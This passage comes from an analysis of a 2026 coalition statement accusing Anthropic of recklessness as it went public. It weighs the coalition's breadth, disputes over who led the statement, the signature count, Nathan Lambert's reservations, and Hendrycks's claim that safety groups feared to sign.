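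The coalition's breadth is also an advantage, because opponents can't easily dismiss a list that includes Pinker and Verdon as the work of a "doomer cult". Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", and this disagreement makes their agreement about Anthropic informative. Critics could still ask who was in charge. The Center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that the Center "joined" a rare coalition, but *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says that the Center led the statement.

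By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed the statement. Anthropic's share sale still raised over $81 billion, but that measures what investors thought of Anthropic. To find out whether the statement helped independent advocates, someone would have to ask people how much they trust those advocates, both before and after they read it.

Some people who disliked Anthropic's conduct were unwilling to sign the statement. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for AI models that anyone can download, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong. Hendrycks said that many AI safety groups had privately agreed with it but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. He didn't name them, so outsiders can't check his claim. If he is right, signing was risky, which makes the signatures of groups with something to lose more convincing. It would also mean that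 some groups that present themselves as independent of Anthropic feel unable to criticise it in public.
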